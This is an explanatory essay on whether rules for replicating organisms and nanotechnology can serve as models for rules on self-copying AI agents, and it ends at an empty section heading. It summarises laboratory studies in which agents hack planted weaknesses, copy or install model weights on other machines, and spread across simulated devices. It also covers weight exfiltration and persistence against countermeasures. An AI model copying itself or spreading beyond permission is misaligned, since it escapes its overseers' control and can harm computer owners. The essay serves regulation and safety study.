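# Rules for self-replicating organisms and nanotechnology as models for rules on self-copying AI

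## Why things that copy themselves get their own rules

A replicator is anything that can bring about working copies of itself, alone or with the help of a host. Bacteria, viruses and computer worms are replicators. A newer kind is the self-copying agent, an AI system that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person carrying out the steps. So far, researchers have produced such agents only in test environments. Since the mid-1970s, scientists and governments have written special rules for replicators, including bacteria with foreign genes, modified crops, and pathogens that an experiment might make more dangerous. One private group wrote rules for molecular machines that nobody had yet built. People regulating self-copying AI will naturally look to these rules first, though it is far from obvious how much of the older thinking applies to software.

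### What reproduction changes

Most rules on dangerous substances limit their quantity. A regulator caps the lead in drinking water or the sulphur from a chimney. A factory that emits half as much does roughly half the harm, and a spill stops growing once someone closes the valve.

A limit by weight or number does little to control living things, because they can multiply after release. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which governs the release of genetically modified organisms, states that organisms released in large or small amounts may reproduce in the environment and cross national frontiers, and that the effects may be irreversible.

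Epidemiologists describe such growth with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy produces before something removes it. If R stays below 1, spread dies out, but if it stays above 1, the population can grow until it runs short of hosts or food, or until someone intervenes. R depends on the setting as well as the replicator. The same bacterium may thrive in warm broth and dwindle in dry soil, and a computer worm that spreads quickly through unpatched machines stalls among patched ones. A regulator can therefore target the replicator or the places it might enter.

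A single escape can therefore be enough to start the spread, though a lone copy may die out by chance even where R is above 1. Regulators have to keep down the chance that anything gets out at all, and that chance rises with every additional holder. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a replicator out, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With a poison, the same figures would mean an average of one leak a year, which might be tolerable if the leak were small. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, saw a similar difficulty with bans, since a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective may still leave 0.01 per cent to build and use the technology.

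Things that copy themselves are also harder to recall. A carmaker knows roughly how many cars with faulty brakes it sold, and each repair leaves one fewer on the road. Nobody has such a count for a replicator that has escaped, and one overlooked copy can start the spread again. Eradication is sometimes possible, as the worldwide vaccination campaign against smallpox showed, but the drafters of the European directive could promise little. They wrote in the preamble that "means should be sought" to retrieve modified organisms in an emergency. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, are similarly cautious about AI that spreads by itself. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes their advice to harden computer systems against replicators and also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

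A technology can be new and hazardous without raising any of these problems. Jacobstein expected extended versions of existing workplace and environmental rules to suffice for particles smaller than 100 nanometres, which people may inhale or absorb through the skin. But he wanted restrictions on the design of machines that could build more machines like themselves. Copying alone doesn't make something dangerous, either, since baker's yeast replicates in kitchens all over the world and nobody needs a licence for it.

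### What a replicator takes from its surroundings

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, defines a replicator very broadly, as an entity that can give rise to a copy of itself. It repeats a remark that a letter is a self-replicating machine in an environment of photocopiers, and that a letter with a $50 coupon on it would replicate better than a dull one because more people would help copy it. It also quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who asked in 1872 whether red clover has no reproductive system merely because it needs the bumblebee. Every replicator depends on something outside itself, and what a rule can do about a replicator depends largely on how much it needs from outside and who controls the supply.

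A bacterium carries nearly everything it needs to copy itself, including its genes and the machinery that reads and copies them. It depends on its surroundings for food, water and a tolerable temperature. A virus carries little besides genes, so it can multiply only by entering a suitable living cell, whose machinery then makes the new viruses. A computer worm, which Scientific American describes as malware that spreads between devices autonomously, is more like a virus. It consists of instructions and relies on a processor, electricity and a network connection that belong to somebody else. Self-replicating software dates from the 1960s, according to Freitas and Merkle. In 1988 Robert Morris of Cornell University wrote a worm to measure the size of the young internet and lost control of it.

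A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. Training sets the numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. By itself, the model only turns text into more text, and it normally cannot read its own weights. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that turns its output into actions, such as running commands or opening files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the file system that holds its weights could copy the file and start a new instance of itself.

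A complete replica, as defined in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), includes the file, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the code needs to start. The agent also has to obtain a computer and install the copy on it. The copy then has to be able to do the same without human oversight, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats as part of self-replication.

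Far fewer computers can host a large model than can host a worm. Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* emphasize the problem of size, arguing that an agent that moved hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This argument is fair for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Anthropic reported on 12 October 2026 that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices with an internet connection, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026).

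How easily an agent can copy itself also depends on who holds its weights. Some developers keep the weights file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others release an open-weights model, publishing the file for anyone to download, and cannot recall it afterwards. An agent that runs on closed weights would have to obtain a guarded file before it could copy itself in full, while with open weights the new computer can download the file from a public site. Freitas and Merkle mention a NASA study whose participants noted that self-replication would be very simple for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. An agent with open weights is close to that position, because other people have already built the computers and published the file.

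Some self-copying agents might not carry their own model. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects early replicators of this kind to call a leading provider's model over the internet. They would presumably copy their instructions and stored notes. The provider is then part of the host, and can cut off an agent it recognises. An agent that carries its own weights can't be cut off centrally in this way, which is one of the problems Anthropic's researchers warned about.

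Software has been copying itself for sixty years. The theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne thinks the new part is the range of things an AI model can do while it spreads, such as writing a deceptive email to suit its recipient. This seems right, and it matters for R. An ordinary worm loses its hosts as their owners repair the flaw it exploits, but an agent that can look for a different flaw may keep them.

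Software looks easier to handle than biology in one respect. Freitas and Merkle distinguish replication, which produces an identical copy, from reproduction, which allows changes that later generations inherit. They believe engineers can make artificial replicators inherently safe, but probably not most artificial reproducers, because reproducers can evolve. A copied weights file is identical to the original, so copying weights doesn't lead to Darwinian evolution, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* also notes. However, an agent's instructions and tools are stored outside the weights, and an agent that can write files may be able to change them.

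### Four older regimes

Laboratory containment is the oldest of the regimes. In 1974 leading biologists suspended their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume it. In *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should proceed behind physical and biological barriers, with the strictest standards at the start. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, and laboratories now also grade their precautions from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4. NIH released a draft successor to the guidelines on 19 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

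Release approval covers organisms that someone intends to release. The European Union adopted its first directive on this in 1990 and replaced it with the current one in 2001. Anyone who wants to release a modified organism must first assess the risks, notify a national authority and wait for its consent. They may reduce containment only step by step, and only if the evaluation of earlier steps supports the next.

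Gain-of-function oversight covers research that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an executive order of 5 May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 US policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for work it classes as dangerous and requires an independent review before an agency funds work that might turn out to be dangerous.

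The Foresight guidelines began at a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, sponsored by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The June 2000 draft ruled out artificial replicators that could replicate "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Jacobstein, who wrote the 2006 version, took the NIH guidelines as a successful precedent. Lewis (2009) objected that the biologists at Asilomar already had a working technique, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was decades away and most scientists doubted it.

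### Where a rule can act

Lewis's objection is partly about timing. A rule can apply before anyone creates the capability, while those who have it keep it contained, or at release.

| Point of intervention | Older regimes | Counterpart for self-copying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the capability exists | Gain-of-function review; Foresight's design restrictions | Decisions about what to train and which abilities to develop |
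| During containment | Laboratory biosafety levels; traits that stop an organism living outside | Guarded weights; agents on isolated test networks |
| At release | Consent for the release of modified organisms | Publication of weights; open internet access for an agent |

Acting before creation avoids the escape problem, but the regulator has to forbid or delay work before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and loses whatever good the work would have done. It is also hard to say when that point comes in AI. A virologist who sets out to make a virus more transmissible can describe the experiment in advance, but an AI developer might produce a model that can copy itself without planning to, because copying requires skills that customers pay for, such as programming and administering computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran some of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6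 and GPT-5.4, which are general-purpose models. The US policy on pathogens provides for similar surprises by requiring a researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous work to halt it at once and report it within 24 hours.

Containment lets people study a replicator and learn from small mistakes, but it must hold everywhere the replicator is kept, for as long as anyone keeps it. Model weights pose a further problem because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

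Refusing permission for something that copies itself works only before its release. Regulators can approve a modified crop in stages, with a small field trial before a large one. Model weights can't be published in stages, because the first download puts the file beyond the developer's control. A company that offers the same model only through its own servers can still withdraw it, so a rule would have to treat these two kinds of release differently. After an escape or a mistaken approval, the only option left is to find and remove the copies.

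Anyone who drafts or evaluates a rule on self-copying agents faces eight tasks. The older regimes contain an answer to each, but drafters and evaluators need to check each answer against how software behaves before applying it to these agents.

1. Decide what counts as a self-copying agent.
2. Judge how dangerous a given agent is.
3. Review research that could create the capability.
4. Set containment levels for laboratories and test environments.
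5. Build limits into the replicator itself, so that it fails outside its intended setting.
6. Design systems that do their work without any uncontrolled replication.
7. Approve or refuse release.
8. Find and remove copies after an escape.

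## Deciding what counts as a self-copying agent

Computers routinely copy files, as when phones back up photographs, companies mirror their websites on second servers, or update programs fetch newer versions of themselves. A definition of self-copying agents has to exclude nearly all of this copying but include an agent that spreads from machine to machine. Developers also have to be able to apply the definition before anything has gone wrong. The people who wrote rules for molecular machines and for modified organisms faced much the same problem, and their solutions differ greatly.

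### The Foresight and Cartagena definitions

In the 2006 Foresight guidelines, Jacobstein defined an autonomous replicator as a device containing machinery that can process materials and build a device like itself. The replicator must also contain the design instructions for doing so and a mechanism that interprets them.

This definition excludes ordinary manufacturing. A molecular factory that makes a million identical water filters is not an autonomous replicator, because it cannot make another factory. A machine that can copy itself only while someone transmits instructions to it isn't one either, and the guidelines favour such designs.

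A free-living bacterium would satisfy the definition, since it carries its own machinery as well as its genes. A virus, even one as dangerous as smallpox, would not, because it uses the machinery of the cell it infects. This exclusion is a serious fault when the definition is applied to software, though it was a minor one in the original text, which dealt with machines nobody had built.

An AI agent does not meet the Foresight definition, whether or not one counts the computer it runs on as part of it. The agent alone fails for the same reason as a virus, since it relies on a computer that somebody else built. The agent and computer together do contain an interpreter, but they would have to build another computer to meet the definition, and an agent that copies itself only occupies one that already exists.

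*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, uses a much broader definition. Article 3 defines a living organism as "any biological entity capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", including viruses, viroids (small rings of RNA that infect plants) and sterile organisms. An entity can therefore qualify without having its own machinery for replication, or without replicating at all if it can transfer genetic material.

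The Protocol's definition of a living organism includes sterile organisms, so a developer cannot exempt a fish from the rules by making it sterile. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model trained to refuse to copy itself. The training might fail, or someone might undo it. If the definition excluded models trained this way, nobody would have a duty to check that the training worked.

Taken literally, the Protocol covers no software, because software is not biological. A drafter could adapt the wording to "any entity capable of transferring or replicating instructions". That would cover computer worms and self-copying agents, but also every backup program, email client and web browser. The Protocol's own definition of a living organism is similarly broad, since it includes wheat and earthworms. The Protocol therefore regulates only living *modified* organisms, so its scope depends mostly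 on the word "modified".

### Process, lists and outcomes

The Cartagena Protocol defines a modified organism by the process that produced it. The organism must have a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, which means either laboratory techniques on DNA or RNA or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. The techniques must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and traditional breeding does not count. The European directive on releases likewise defines a modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally.

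A process trigger is easy to apply because scientists know which techniques they have used, but it is a poorer guide to danger. It covers a weak plant made with recombinant DNA but not an invasive one bred by ordinary crossing.

AI rules that apply based on how a model was made usually use the amount of computation that went into training. Amendments to California's frontier AI bill excluded models below a compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. Developers can measure computation fairly well, but it is partly misleading as a test for replication, because a small model is easier to move and can run on more computers. A rule could instead depend on whether a developer trained the model to hack or to administer servers, but general training in programming teaches many of the same skills.

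Lists are simpler still. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), a bill introduced by Senator Rand Paul, uses one. The bill would create a board to review federally funded life sciences research, and it covers work on "potential pandemic pathogens", which it first defines by their properties. Such a pathogen is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and likely either to cause significant illness or death or to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. The bill then names groups that count, including influenza viruses, the plague bacterium, and the virus groups to which SARS, Nipah and Ebola belong. It also includes "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on existing federal lists, but only those listed on the date of enactment. Agents added later would have to qualify by their properties.

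A researcher can look up a virus on a list in a minute, but a list of AI models would go out of date much faster. Anyone who has downloaded open weights can retrain them slightly and publish the result under another name. Changing a single number in the file is enough that its digital fingerprint no longer matches the original's.

The same bill uses an outcome trigger when it defines gain-of-function research as research with "the potential to enhance the transmissibility or virulence" of such a pathogen. The definition covers any technique that might produce that result. The US policy of July 2026 also uses an outcome trigger and lists seven outcomes. An outcome trigger comes closest to the actual worry, but someone has to predict the result of an experiment before it is done, and competent people will disagree. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" recurs throughout the definitions in Paul's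 bill.

Drafters can combine these triggers, as the bill does for influenza. Influenza viruses are on the list, but seasonal ones are exempt unless someone has manipulated them to include genetic sequences from a potential pandemic pathogen. The list covers known pathogens, the description of properties covers those not yet discovered, and the process trigger covers manipulated seasonal viruses that would otherwise be exempt.

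American state bills on AI tend to focus on outcomes, which they define as damage. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* concerns foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* sets its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people or a billion dollars. California's amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the California State Assembly analysis.

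This approach works better for poisons than for replicators. Suppose an agent has spread to several thousand computers but so far has done nothing except run on them. Under the Massachusetts wording, someone would have to argue that it poses a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They might succeed, but the agent could keep copying itself while they argued.

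### Replication in AI laws and red lines

*Recital 110*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024, lists risks that international discussions have identified in general-purpose models, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties, and this one does not explain when copying becomes self-replication. The Act does not define an AI agent either. In its guidance, the European Commission applies the rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems to agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system.

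The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign it agree to consider a model's ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" as a possible source of systemic risk. They must also consider self-replication as one way people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

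The code's glossary has no entry for self-replication. It does define "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the weights or associated assets, or transferring them from secure storage. A signatory that finds or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a serious security breach of this kind has five days to report it.

Exfiltration overlaps only partly with replication. Access to the weights file is enough, so the definition can apply even if no copy ever runs. But it does not cover an agent with open weights that breaks into a stranger's computer and downloads its own weights from a public website, because the developer does not keep the published file in secure storage. The code would probably class the break-in as a cyberattack, which carries the same five-day deadline, whether or not the agent copied itself.

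Scientists have proposed a much blunter rule. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed a joint statement after a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, so an agent could not avoid the rule by changing a few numbers in its copy or training a successor.

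The words "be able to" make this a rule about capability, so a system can break it without ever having copied itself. The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems will not break it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, accordingly describes the proposal as a ban on developing systems with this capability. Researchers have already produced self-copying agents in test environments, so some existing systems arguably break the rule.

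The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote their own framework for managing risks from frontier AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's report applying it, defines self-replication as the autonomous deployment of a complete, working replica on other machines "without human supervision". Crossing one of the framework's yellow lines calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line calls for a halt to development or deployment. In July 2025 the laboratory placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication and none in the red zone, but developers have since released far more capable models.

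Supervision is different from approval. An owner who tells an agent to copy itself and then goes home has approved the copying but is not supervising it. An engineer may also watch an agent do something that nobody approved. The Shanghai definition has another gap, because it requires the agent to replicate its weights and so excludes an agent that relies on a company's model and copies only its own instructions and notes.

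The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes self-replication as "AI autonomously replicating across compute", where compute means the computers on which a model runs. This description does not mention permission, which makes sense for the institute's laboratory tests, where the testers have permitted everything. But a law with the same wording would treat an authorised installation and a break-in alike.

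In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. The definition reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the ban would also cover dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It might therefore apply to an agent with a working copy elsewhere, since switching off the first computer would no longer stop the agent. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

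### Four copies

An example makes the differences between these definitions clearer. Suppose a company runs an agent on its own server. Here are four ways the agent might be copied.

- A backup program copies the agent's files to another drive every night.
- The agent starts several helper agents, which run the same model, on its owner's cloud account in order to split up a large job.
- The owner tells the agent to install itself on a second server, and it does so without further help.
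- The agent breaks into a stranger's computer and installs itself there, although nobody told it to.

The Beijing red line can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a human must both approve the copying and assist with it, so an agent that can copy itself without assistance crosses the line even if it has approval. On the loose reading, either approval or assistance is enough. The red line also concerns what a system can do, so the last column of the table records whether each event would be evidence that the agent has crossed it. The Cartagena column uses the wording adapted to software because the actual text would exclude all four cases.

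| Case | Foresight | Cartagena, adapted | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, since the agent does not do the copying |
| Helper agents | Not covered | Covered | Covered on the strict reading; on the loose one, it depends whether access to the account amounts to explicit approval |
| Second server, on instruction | Not covered | Covered | Covered on the strict reading only |
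| Stranger's computer | Not covered | Covered | Covered on both readings |

The Foresight definition excludes everything and the adapted Cartagena definition includes everything, so neither distinguishes a backup from a break-in. The Beijing wording is better, but on the strict reading it treats an installation the owner ordered the same as an attack on a stranger. The loose reading distinguishes the two only if the agent acts on its own initiative. If a criminal tells an agent to spread across other people's computers, the agent has explicit human approval, so the loose reading doesn't cover the copying.

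### Permission as the trigger

The stranger is the only person in these four cases who has not agreed to anything, which suggests that a rule based on permission might work better than one based on copying. Computer-crime laws generally work this way, punishing only unauthorised access. The European Commission's code does something similar for weights that a developer has not released. Signatories keep a registry of every device that stores the weights and set up alerts for copying to "unmanaged devices". A nightly backup to a registered drive triggers no alert, but a copy to any other machine does, whoever made it. Software can check whether a device is registered much more easily than it can apply a phrase such as "human supervision".

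A drafter would still have to specify whose consent counts. An agent's owner can consent to copying the agent, but only a computer's owner can consent to the copy running there, and the criminal's agent has only the criminal's consent. Consent is harder to judge when the computer is rented. An agent that opens a cloud account under a false name and pays the bills has, in a sense, the cloud company's consent. A rule could disregard consent obtained by deception, or it could require an identifiable person to be responsible for each account.

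Permission to copy also has to expire. A copy on the second server has the same instructions as the original and may act on them again, so one approval could authorise many successive copies. To prevent this, an approval could specify the destination and the number of copies, and expire once the agent has made them.

The main objection to relying on permission alone is that authorised copies can multiply too. A company might let its agent rent servers and start new instances whenever business is good. Every copy would have permission, but the number could still grow faster than anyone could check them, because permission does not lower the reproduction number, R. If the agent has a serious flaw, all its authorised copies will probably share it.

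Counting an agent as self-copying only when it copies itself without permission also creates a timing problem, because nobody can identify it until it has broken the rule. Reviewers would have had no reason to examine the research that produced it, and the laboratory would have had no duty to contain it. The Cartagena Protocol avoids this problem by keeping the definition separate from the permission. A modified maize plant is a living modified organism both before and after anyone applies for approval.

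It therefore seems best to base review, testing and containment on capability, so that they apply to any agent that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person carrying out the steps. Copying would be a breach if it was done without permission, and someone would then have to report and stop it.

Under this scheme the backup raises no issue, because the agent has done nothing and the stored file isn't running. The installation on the second server brings the agent under the rule without breaching it, but the break-in is a breach. The helper agents are a problem for the definition because, if they run on other computers, it covers an ordinary way of dividing up work and therefore many commercial products. A drafter could keep the definition and impose lighter duties where the owner or the company that supplies the model can shut down every instance at once.

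"Itself" also needs a definition. If it means an identical file, a trivial change takes a copy outside the rule. The Beijing wording, "similar or greater abilities", would cover the changed copy, but it would also cover an unrelated model of equal skill that the agent sets up. A narrower rule might cover any copy that runs on the same weights or a modified version of them, and any copy that keeps the agent's instructions and stored notes. The second part would cover agents that rely on a company's model instead of carrying their own.

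Whether an agent "can" copy itself depends on the tools it has and on how hard someone tries to find out. The same model may fail without internet access and succeed with it. According to MeriTalk, the Sanders bill covers systems that exhibit the relevant capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them, and a rule on replication could borrow that phrase. The European Commission's code requires signatories to test models with tools like those the models will have in use, and with at least the skill of a likely misuser. Where appropriate, evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards. An agent that refrains from copying itself only because its developer trained it to refuse would then count as self-copying, much as a sterile fish counts as a living organism.

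## Judging how dangerous a given agent is

A rule for all self-copying agents will cover some that rarely manage to copy themselves and others that might spread across the internet, so regulators need a way to grade them. Biologists assign each pathogen to a risk group before they choose laboratory precautions. Most of the traits they consider have a counterpart in software, but the match is often poor, and AI researchers have measured only a few of these counterparts.

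### How biologists grade pathogens

The NIH guidelines divide organisms into four risk groups. Group 1 organisms, such as the K-12 laboratory strain of E. coli, do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 pathogens cause diseases that are rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 pathogens cause serious or lethal diseases for which a treatment or vaccine may exist. Group 4 pathogens, such as the Marburg virus, cause serious or lethal diseases for which there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

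This grouping gives less weight to how easily a pathogen spreads than one might expect. A person with measles can infect a dozen or more others where nobody is immune, but measles is in group 2, presumably because there is a good vaccine.

Researchers start with the organism's risk group, then consider the particular strain and the work they plan to do with it. A strain that has permanently lost the genes that made it virulent may need fewer precautions than its relatives, and one that has gained a gene for a toxin may need more. The table lists the main traits biologists weigh and the nearest equivalent of each in a self-copying agent.

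| Trait of a pathogen | Closest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Severity of the disease | Damage the agent does |
| Route of transmission | Means of getting into another computer |
| Infectious dose | Size of the weights |
| Stability outside the host | Persistence |
| Host range | Range of hardware that can run the agent |
| Available treatment | Available countermeasures |

### How well the traits match

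Doctors can predict the severity of a disease fairly well from earlier patients, but the damage an AI agent does depends largely on its instructions. Copies with identical weights might only use electricity, or they might encrypt a hospital's records, and whoever writes their instructions can quickly switch them from one task to the other. An agent's past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and a regulator would do better to grade the worst damage the model is capable of.

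Most pathogens spread by only a few routes. Rabies, for example, spreads mainly through bites and will not suddenly start spreading through drinking water. An AI agent, by contrast, might enter a computer through a software flaw, a stolen password or a rented account, and try another way when one fails. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that an AI replicator could also figure out unfamiliar devices on its own, which ordinary malware can't do. Zhou and Freeman are members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and their paper is the 12 October report that newspapers covered.

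Infectious dose is the measure of a pathogen's danger that applies least well to AI agents. Inhaling about ten tularaemia bacteria may be enough to infect someone, whereas a healthy adult usually has to swallow many thousands of Salmonella. A small weights file, like a small dose, is easier to pass on. But a larger dose makes infection more likely, while a second copy of the same file adds nothing and half a file is useless. An agent with open weights may not need to send the file at all, because the new machine can download it from a public site.

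The weights file can also be split among several hosts. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in the file) on 15 cheap Android TV boxes, each holding two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). A few plant viruses similarly split their genes among separate particles.

In software, stability outside the host could mean how long a stored model lasts or how long a running agent keeps going. A weights file on a forgotten disk is like an anthrax spore, which can lie in soil for decades and still cause disease. The file does nothing until someone runs it, but it doesn't decay much. A running agent is more fragile because it has to survive restarts and avoid being noticed by administrators. A regulator should probably rate the two separately, since a model might be easy to store for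 years but bad at staying on a computer that somebody else maintains.

Host range applies to AI better. Smallpox infected only people, which made it easier to eradicate, while rabies can infect any mammal. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Smaller models can run on almost any hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on a single-board computer that controls part of Saxton's house. The model followed his three rules but then made an error, trying to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

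An agent may also be able to run on a device, but only slowly. The 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to take days to double, which is slow for malware. A population that doubled every three days would still grow from one copy to about a thousand in a month.

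Treatments correspond to patches, disconnection and other countermeasures. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures for Mirai, malware that took over cameras and routers in 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice. The second figure is high partly because restarting a device removed Mirai from it. An agent that could survive a restart would presumably last longer, so the value of a countermeasure depends on the agent's persistence. It also depends on whether the agent can find a way around it. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics too, but an agent might evade a countermeasure by reading about how it works.

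### What the replication tests found

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's abilities to acquire resources, copy itself, and cope with new obstacles. Researchers have since tested these abilities either one step at a time or as a complete process.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the steps separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, contains 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of secure storage, installing a replica on a computer, and keeping it there for a long time. They concluded that the five models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. In AISI's results for seven models, the best ones were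 consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface. They had more trouble installing replicas and keeping access to the computer.

AISI does not claim that a model passing every component could replicate from start to finish. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If replication took ten steps and a model managed each one 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

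Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the complete process. In their first study, they told two open-weight models to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, 11 of which copied themselves at least once in ten trials.

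Each system in the larger study combined an open-weight model with the same supporting software, which let the model plan and run commands. The researchers told the system to replicate itself on a second machine and gave it the login credentials. They did not explain the remaining steps, and they left some necessary programs off the installation list so that the system had to discover what was missing. Both machines were containers, which behave like separate computers, on one powerful server. A trial succeeded only if the copy was running independently and answered a greeting.

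The two best systems succeeded in seven of ten trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, also succeeded. Pan and colleagues give its success rate as 10 per cent in their introduction but 30 per cent in their results. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of about 0.69, and no system whose model scored 39 or less succeeded.

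Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. In its tests, an agent had to break into another computer, without being given credentials, before it could copy itself there. The researchers had planted weaknesses in the target computers and equipped them with processors that could run a model, and they explicitly told the agent to replicate. An expert quoted by Live Science said that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

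Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time, could not copy itself because its weights are closed and it cannot read them. According to the website Live in the Future, the closed models instead installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which the researchers had stored on the first computer. The new agent inherited the instruction to find another machine and replicate, so a definition that includes copies of an agent's instructions would cover it. But it was weaker than its parent. The best Qwen model in the study succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, and all later generations would depend on Qwen.

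That Qwen model had open weights and 27 billion parameters, and it did copy itself, taking about 50 minutes for each successful move. An older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded only 6 to 19 per cent of the time, according to the website CorSummit. The smaller model was therefore both more capable and easier to move. A regulator who graded agents by the size of their weights would have to decide whether to treat smaller models as safer because they may be less capable, or as more dangerous because they are easier to move.

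Anthropic's October report comes closest to examining what might happen outside a laboratory. Besides running a model on TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman tested whether models could spread through a firewalled network of eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. It was too large to run on the devices, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. This was again a strong agent setting up weaker ones. Saxton quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

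### How realistic the tests are

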